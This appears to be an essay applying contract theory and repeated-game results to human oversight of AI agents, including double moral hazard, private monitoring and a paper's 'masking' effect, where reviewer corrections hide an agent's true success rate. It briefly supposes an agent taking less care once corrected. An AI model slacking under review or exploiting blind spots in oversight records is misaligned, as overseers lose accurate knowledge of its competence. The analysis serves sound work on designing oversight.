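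No other division of the output does better than an equal split. Any part of an extra unit that goes to one party is lost to the other, so their efforts always add up to 1 instead of 2, and the total cost of effort is lowest when the two efforts are equal. If the overseer's effort added only half as much to output as the agent's, the best split would give the agent 80%.

If only the agent's effort is hidden and the agent can bear the risk, a surplus of 1 is still possible. As in Sreenivas and Larson's efficient contract, the agent pays a fixed fee and keeps all of the output, so it makes an effort of 1. The overseer also makes an effort of 1, because their agreement requires it and the agent can see whether she does. So when the agent's effort is hidden, letting the agent see the overseer's effort adds 0.25 to the surplus.

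Economists use the term double moral hazard for cases where each side makes an effort the other cannot observe. They use it to explain contracts such as franchises, where the franchisee usually pays a percentage of sales. A flat fee would give the franchisee a stronger reason to work but leave the franchisor little reason to look after the brand.

### A history that both sides know

If two parties deal with each other repeatedly and see each other's efforts, they can do better than a combined payoff of 0.75 per round without a new contract. With an equal split, each gets 0.5 per round when both efforts are 1, and 0.375 when both are 0.5. A party that cuts its effort to 0.5 while the other's stays at 1 gets 0.625 in that round. If both then keep their efforts at 0.5 permanently, the party that cut first gains 0.125 once and loses 0.125 in every later round. Full effort is therefore an equilibrium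 as long as a payoff one round later counts for at least half as much as a payoff now.

This plan requires both parties to know when a lapse has occurred. If they see the same sign of it, even an unreliable one, each knows the other will cut back, so each does best to cut back too.

Signs can also be private, as in Kandori and Matsushima's *Private Observation, Communication and Collusion* (1998), which uses the example of firms that have agreed to keep prices high. A firm can't see its rivals' secret discounts. It sees only its own sales, and a drop in sales may have another cause.

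Suppose the overseer and the agent each get a private sign of the other's effort that is sometimes wrong, and each plans to reduce their own effort permanently after a bad sign. In the first round, both make a full effort, but the overseer gets a bad sign. She expects the agent to have followed the plan, so she concludes that the sign is wrong. If the errors are independent, her sign also gives her no information about what the agent saw, so the agent is just as likely to keep working as if her sign had been good. If a full effort is her better choice after a good sign, it is therefore also better after a bad one, and she won't punish the agent by cutting back. The agent can work this out and has no reason to make an effort.

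Communication can restore a common history. If the parties publicly announce what they saw, they can base later behaviour on the announcements, which everyone knows. Kandori and Matsushima construct equilibria in which players volunteer this information. Their results support the widespread belief that communication helps firms to collude.

But the announcements have to be truthful. A party that gains by reporting a lapse will invent one, and a party that loses by reporting one will keep quiet. So a player's report must not affect its own payoff, as with the overseer who had to give up 2.5 either way. This is easier with three or more players, because a penalty taken from one player on another's evidence can go to a third instead of being wasted.

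Compte's *Communication in Repeated Games with Imperfect Private Monitoring* (1998) shows that players lose less in deterring lapses if they delay their announcements. Fuchs points out that his joint reviews resemble the equilibria in both papers. For three or more players, Compte proves a version of the folk theorem. Folk theorems generally state that sufficiently patient players can sustain almost any outcome that is better for all of them than what they would get without cooperation. Compte also shows that two players can almost always get close to an efficient outcome.

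Later work showed that communication isn't necessary. Sugaya (2011) proves in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring* that a folk theorem usually holds without it, if each player's evidence can take enough different forms. Miyagawa, Miyahara and Sekiguchi (2004) prove another such theorem for games in which a player must give up some payoff to see the others' actions accurately, and it holds however large that loss is. The simple plan of cutting back after a bad sign still fails. These theorems show only that cooperative equilibria exist, and the same games also have equilibria in which nobody ever cooperates.

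### Records that mix competence and correction

When a reviewer's corrections hide how good an AI agent is, *Minimal Oversight* calls the effect masking. If the agent gets a share *r* of its outputs right and the reviewer catches a share *c* of the faults, the delivered quality is

*r* + (1 − *r*)*c*

An overseer who sees only the delivered quality can't work out both the agent's success rate and the share of its faults that are repaired. In the earlier software example, 90% of the delivered changes were right because the agent was right 80% of the time and half of its faults were repaired. The agent's success rate could fall to 60% and the delivered quality would still be 90% if the reviewer began to catch three quarters of the faults. If the overseer then took the 90% for the agent's own success rate and dropped the reviews, the delivered quality would fall to 60%.

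An overseer who knows *r* and *c* separately can calculate how much review she needs. In one of the paper's examples, the agent is right 55% of the time, the reviewer catches 65% of the faults in the outputs she reviews, and the target is 80%. The reviewer must then review about 85% of the outputs.

The evidence for masking comes from simulations. A rule that set the agent's authority according to the corrected record granted 36% too much authority. In a simulated chain of five stages, where each stage worked from the previous stage's corrected output, the ratio of corrected to uncorrected success rose from 1.77 at the first stage to 2.20 at the last. The paper also reconstructs a software workflow with 2,400 items, in which the review stage's success rate was 62% before correction and 90% after.

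These results mostly confirm that the simulator agrees with the formulas, since both rest on the same assumptions. The size of the effect in real workflows remains unknown. The simulated agents also don't respond to correction, and the reviewer can catch only a fixed share of faults. An agent that did respond might take less care. In the bonus example, if a reviewer repairs half of all failures, care raises the delivered success rate by only 0.2, from 0.7 to 0.9, so a bonus for delivered success has to be 5 instead of 2.5.

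*Minimal Oversight* compares masking to moral hazard but attributes it to the corrector rather than to anything the agent hides. It proposes fixing this by logging results both before and after correction, rather than by changing how the overseer rewards the agent.

The record before correction can depend on the reviewer's diligence too. If an agent gets 60 of 100 outputs right and the reviewer finds 30 of the 40 faults, a log of her findings shows 70 correct outputs. If a less diligent reviewer finds only 20 faults, the log shows 80. The overseer can adjust for this only if the missed faults are discovered later, so that the 30 found in review and the 10 found in use add up to the true 40. *Minimal Oversight* acknowledges that the agent's uncorrected success rate is only partly observable, and suggests estimating it from a sample of outputs taken before correction or from a separate evaluation.

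### When the reward is free, and when it is permission

Some of these losses arise only because the overseer pays the agent's reward herself. If the reward is a number in a training process, as Bergemann and colleagues suggest it may be, she saves nothing by denying a success. She then has no reason to discard anything, so the extra cost of private judgement disappears, along with the reason for joint reviews. In training, a joint review could do harm. In 10 million attempts, a careful agent would incur the penalty for ten failed tasks about once, and an agent that neglected one task would incur it about three times, so an algorithm that learns by trial would hardly ever encounter the penalty.

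The loss from double moral hazard also disappears, because the overseer can reward the agent in full for every extra unit of output and still keep the output herself. Both then make an effort of 1, and the surplus is 1 even though neither sees the other's effort.

Free rewards don't make the overseer's judgement more accurate. A hired rater who will never use the agent has no reason to lie about its work, but also little reason to examine it closely. Doubling the bonus to 5 costs nothing in training and restores the agent's reason to take care, but because the reviewer has corrected the agent's work, the record still doesn't show how the agent would perform without a reviewer.

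When the reward is wider permission, the overseer is again tempted to misreport, because what the agent does with that permission affects her. Suppose the agent values wider access at 2.5. If granting it exposes the overseer to an expected loss of 1, she gains 1 by denying that the agent succeeded. If the access lets the agent do extra work worth 1 to her, she will want to grant it even after a failure. The agent can foresee either response, so it has no reason to take care.

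In the second case, she could commit to an extra review that lowers her payoff by 1 whenever she widens the agent's access. She would then gain nothing by misreporting. But a failure would still deprive the agent of access worth 2.5 without benefiting anyone, so the expected waste would again be 0.5, plus the loss from the reviews.

Joint reviews can also become useful again. If the overseer withholds the wider access only when every task under review has failed, the agent must value that access at 12.5 or more for her to review two tasks together, and at 62.5 or more for three.
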